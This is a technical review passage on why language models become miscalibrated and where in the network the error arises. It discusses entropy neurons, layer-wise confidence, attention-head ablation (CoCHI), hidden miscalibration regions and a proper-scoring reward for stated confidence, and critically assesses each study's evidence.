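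Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, often uses human preferences or other rewards instead of cross-entropy. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after such training, though it doesn't rule it out. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes models as losing calibration during this stage. Post-training can change layers throughout the network, so the loss alone doesn't show which part is responsible.

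### Neurons that lower confidence through unused directions

Some language models have a built-in counterpart of temperature scaling. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied "entropy neurons" in the final layer in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the hidden state. Entropy neurons add long vectors, but in directions that the output matrix maps to almost zero, so they have little direct effect on the logits. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.

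These neurons work through the normalization step. Let a be the length of the part of the hidden state that the output matrix reads, and b the length of the part it ignores. Leaving aside LayerNorm's other operations, normalization fixes the total length, so the part that the matrix reads ends up proportional to

a / √(a² + b²)

Increasing b from zero therefore has the same effect as a temperature of

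T = √(1 + b²/a²)

If a = 10, adding an ignored part of length 10 gives T = 1.41, and adding one of length 17.3 gives T = 2. The token ranking hardly changes, but confidence falls. Unlike in ordinary temperature scaling, the model can set a different temperature for each token it predicts.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activity with its average and measured the change in loss, first normally and then with the LayerNorm scale held constant. For 100 random neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale constant removed much of the effect, and sometimes almost all of it. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

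One experiment traced the signal back to earlier layers. When a passage repeats, a model can copy the earlier text and becomes very confident. In GPT-2 Small, one entropy neuron counteracted this. Holding its activity at the level from the first copy of the passage lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70% during the second. Disabling an attention head that detects repetition, in a middle layer, reduced the neuron's activity. (Attention heads move information between tokens.)

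If the head is the output matrix alone, entropy neurons belong to the feature extractor. But they can lower confidence in this way only because certain directions have little or no direct effect on the matrix's output, so the mechanism depends on both parts. Stolfo and colleagues measured entropy and loss but not ECE, so their results explain how a model adjusts its confidence but not why it may be miscalibrated.

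Some language models have neurons before the output matrix that move predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens, and these neurons can correct for frequency. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowered the model's confidence by suppressing common tokens, because the model otherwise predicted them more often than their frequency justified. In image classifiers trained on unbalanced data, by contrast, the head itself can favour common classes because their weight rows are longer.

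### Confidence from intermediate layers

Layer-by-layer measurements suggest that the last few layers can worsen calibration. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMMLU, which covers 15 languages, and Belebele, which covers 122. On MMMLU, LLaMA3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other languages. Qwen3, which was pretrained on 119 languages, had a smaller gap, with 12.1% in English and 13.7% in the other languages.

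One study applied the model's own output matrix to the hidden state at every layer. It always took the answer from the final layer and measured confidence at each layer as the probability that layer gave to that answer, so accuracy was the same throughout. In English, calibration improved steadily up to the final layer. In most other languages it was best a few layers earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya, a model designed for many languages.

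The table compares ways of using these layers on MMMLU. AUROC here is the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one. LACE averages a different set of layers for each language.

| Source of confidence | LLaMA3, ECE | LLaMA3, AUROC | Aya, ECE | Aya, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 22.4% | 64.1% | 24.4% | 68.3% |
| Final layer, temperature scaling | 23.4% | 64.1% | 15.4% | 68.3% |
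| Best single layer | 14.3% | 71.4% | 17.6% | 66.7% |
| Average of the better layers | 11.8% | 73.9% | 13.1% | 68.6% |
| LACE | 6.0% | 72.9% | 11.4% | 68.4% |

Aya and LLaMA3 seem to be miscalibrated for different reasons. Aya was overconfident in every language, and using earlier layers hardly changed its AUROC. Much of its error therefore looks like excess logit scale, which temperature scaling can partly correct. In LLaMA3, earlier layers separated correct from wrong answers considerably better than the final layer did, so scale doesn't explain all of its error.

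Zhou and colleagues suggest that the final layer adapts too closely to English, but they did not train a new head for each layer, which Wang and Zhang did with image networks. The output matrix was trained on the final layer's states, so each layer's confidence also depends on how well its states suit that matrix. A new head on the final hidden states might recover LLaMA3's missing information.

Some of the ECEs are hard to reconcile with the Brier scores. In Arabic, LLaMA3 had an accuracy of 38%, an ECE of 33% and a Brier score of 0.24. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Giving every answer a confidence of 38% would score 0.24, and an ECE of 33% should add at least 0.33² = 0.11. The total could only come down to 0.24 if the confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones very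 well, but the AUROC was just 61%. The ECE and the Brier score may have been calculated from different versions of the confidence.

The improvement also depends on how the layer is chosen. On Bengali maths problems, where accuracy was 18%, choosing the best layer cut one measure's ECE from 66.0% to 1.6%. An early layer that gave every answer a score of about 18% would also have a low ECE. In a fairer test, where layers were chosen on separate validation data, LACE cut the average ECE on these maths problems from 35.5% to 19.1%, but in English it raised the ECE from 14.8% to 18.1%.

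*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* tracked the probability of the final prediction across the layers of five models on 12 datasets. The probability changed in largely the same way for certain and uncertain outputs, so these changes may reveal little about how reliable an answer is. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) tracks calibration across the layers of language models, as a complement to explanations based on entropy neurons and the output matrix.

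### Attention heads and overconfident errors

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, attribute confident mistakes to certain attention heads and argue that miscalibration does not arise only in the output. Their method, CoCHI, switches off a few heads and leaves the output matrix unchanged.

CoCHI sorts a small set of questions by whether the model's answer is correct and whether its confidence is at least 50%. For each of the four groups, it gives every attention head a gate between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. With the model's weights frozen, it then trains the gates to reproduce the model's own answers. One version of the training pushes the gates towards 0, and a head whose gate stays high gets a high "necessary" score. The other version pushes them towards 1, which gives a "sufficient" score. CoCHI counts a head as supporting a group's answers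 if both scores are at least 0.5.

The candidates for removal are the heads that support confident errors and the heads that do not support confident correct answers. CoCHI ranks them by the larger of their two scores and switches off the top few, typically six to eight, for every question. These are the ECEs on four multiple-choice datasets:

| Dataset | LLaMA-3.1-8B, temperature scaling | LLaMA-3.1-8B, CoCHI | Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling | Gemma-2-9B, CoCHI |
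|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5.69% | 4.90% | 6.60% | 6.01% |
| MedMCQA | 5.57% | 3.65% | 5.56% | 3.80% |
| OpenBookQA | 6.18% | 5.23% | 6.86% | 4.34% |
| MedQA-USMLE | 11.98% | 9.61% | 17.82% | 17.23% |

CoCHI performs best in every comparison, though often by a small margin. For Gemma on MedMCQA, the improvement of 1.8 points is smaller than the reported spread of 2.6 points. The baseline may also be weak. In a test of efficiency, Ren and colleagues fitted each method on only 40 questions. If they did the same here, the fitted temperatures could be far from the best ones.

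The control with random heads is less informative than it seems. Switching off random heads in LLaMA reduced accuracy on MMLU to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and raised the ECE to 43%. But the model has about a thousand attention heads, and removing eight at random would hardly do so much damage. The random set was probably much larger, with as many heads as the set of candidates. In Wang and Veitch's study of truthfulness, edits to random heads often worked just as well, so CoCHI needs a comparison with many random sets of six to eight heads.

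Switching off only the heads that support confident errors reduced accuracy to 20%, so at least some of those heads are also needed for correct answers. CoCHI reduced the ECE more on correct answers with low confidence than on the confident errors it was meant to target. Ren and colleagues show that a change before the output matrix can improve calibration, but not that the error arises in the chosen heads.

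### Hidden errors in different directions

A model can look well calibrated overall while being overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence on two equally common types of question and is right on 60% of one type and 80% of the other. The ECE is zero because overall accuracy is also 70%. A correction that uses only the confidence can't distinguish the two types, but a head that uses the hidden state might.

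Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such differences in 12 base models on four datasets. For each example i, they computed the residual r_i, which is 1 or 0 for the outcome minus the model's confidence. They then estimated the local error at a new input x from similar examples:

δ(x) = Σ K(x, x_i) r_i / Σ K(x, x_i)

The weight K is larger for examples closer to x. A negative δ indicates overconfidence, and a positive δ indicates underconfidence.

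Measuring closeness between raw final hidden states gave calibration error estimates that were mostly negative and varied little, showing broad overconfidence. A map of the hidden states, trained to bring together examples with similar calibration errors, revealed stronger overconfidence in some regions and underconfidence in others. Raw hidden states identified a region with a higher calibration error than the whole dataset in 58% of the 48 pairings of model and dataset, compared with 80% for the learned map.

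The search could find patterns in noise, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar repeated it with shuffled labels for six pairings. For Qwen3-8B on a dataset of human preferences, the worst region's calibration error exceeded the overall error by 0.135 with real labels and by 0.063 with shuffled ones. The gap was larger with real labels in all six pairings, though noise evidently accounts for some of it.

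Raw hidden states gave a poor result, but they must contain the relevant information because the learned map has no other input. Distances between raw states probably reflect subject matter more than reliability. These findings suggest that the output matrix leaves useful information about errors unused. But if the map is a multi-layer network, as in the synthetic tests, a linear output matrix might be unable to use the same information.

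### A larger classification head after probing

The output layer can worsen calibration when its weights grow too large. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, studied RoBERTa-base, an older language model, with a small classification head in place of the output matrix. Linear probing then fine-tuning trains the new head on frozen features, then trains the head and features together. This reverses the order of two-stage training.

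Probing greatly increases the norm of the head's weights. Under Tomihari and Sato's approximation, doubling these weights doubles the change in the features at each subsequent training step and quadruples the resulting change in the logits. The features therefore need to move only half as far to produce the same change in the logits, which helps preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

The researchers expected the longer head to cause overconfidence. The table shows results on RTE, a task in which the model decides whether one statement follows from another. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its frozen weights, which uses fewer resources than updating all the weights.

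| Training | Length of head weights | Raw ECE | Calibrated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.78 | 21.16% | 5.13% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 31.0 | 21.72% | 5.48% |
| LoRA | 1.21 | 11.92% | 6.17% |
| Probing, then LoRA | 31.0 | 18.14% | 5.72% |

With LoRA, the model with the longer head had a raw ECE about six points higher. With ordinary fine-tuning, a head about 40 times as long made almost no difference to raw ECE. The fine-tuned features must have compensated for the short head, through their own length or their alignment with its rows. As with image classifiers, head length alone is a poor predictor of miscalibration.

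Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of all four networks to between 5.1% and 6.2%. It removed about half of the ECE with LoRA alone and at least two-thirds in the other three cases, so the common scale of the logits caused much of the error. Because the RTE test set has only 277 examples, much of the remaining ECE could be sampling noise. The comparison omits the probe's ECE before fine-tuning, which would have shown how well a new head on frozen features was calibrated.

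### Training a model to state its confidence

Post-training can also improve calibration if the reward depends on it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write a confidence p after its answer. The reward was 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability q, the expected reward is

2pq − p²

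which is largest when p = q, so honest confidence earns the most.

Training cut the ECE of the stated confidence from 38.3% to 4.9%, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A constant confidence equal to the final accuracy would have scored 0.230, so the stated confidence after training was higher, on average, for correct answers than for wrong ones.

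After training, the hidden states stayed similar to those of the original model, and the clearest changes were in how late layers turned them into a confidence score. Guo, Gu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already contained a signal about its reliability and that training mainly helped the model express it. This supports the claim that features can hold better information than the output conveys. But stated confidence is new text, not the probability of the answer's tokens, and the training was not limited to the output matrix.

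### Testing the output matrix alone

None of these experiments retrains or fixes only the output matrix of a large language model and then measures its calibration. LitCab, a 2024 method that Ren and colleagues cite, comes close by training a linear layer on the final hidden states to predict confidence. The other methods make changes similar to those in the image experiments and share their main weakness, since changing one part of a network can improve calibration even if the error began in another part.

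A direct test could start with a model that became miscalibrated during post-training. An experimenter would freeze everything before the output matrix, retrain the matrix with cross-entropy on held-out questions, and fit a temperature to the old and new versions separately. Some models, including GPT-2, also use the output matrix to represent input tokens, so the experimenter would need to retrain a separate copy to keep the hidden states unchanged.

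As with image classifiers, if the new matrix had a lower cross-entropy than the old one after temperature scaling, that would suggest the old matrix left some information in the hidden states unused. If the two performed equally well, any remaining error would more likely come from the hidden states or from the limits of a linear output layer. Training a small nonlinear head on the same hidden states could distinguish between the two.
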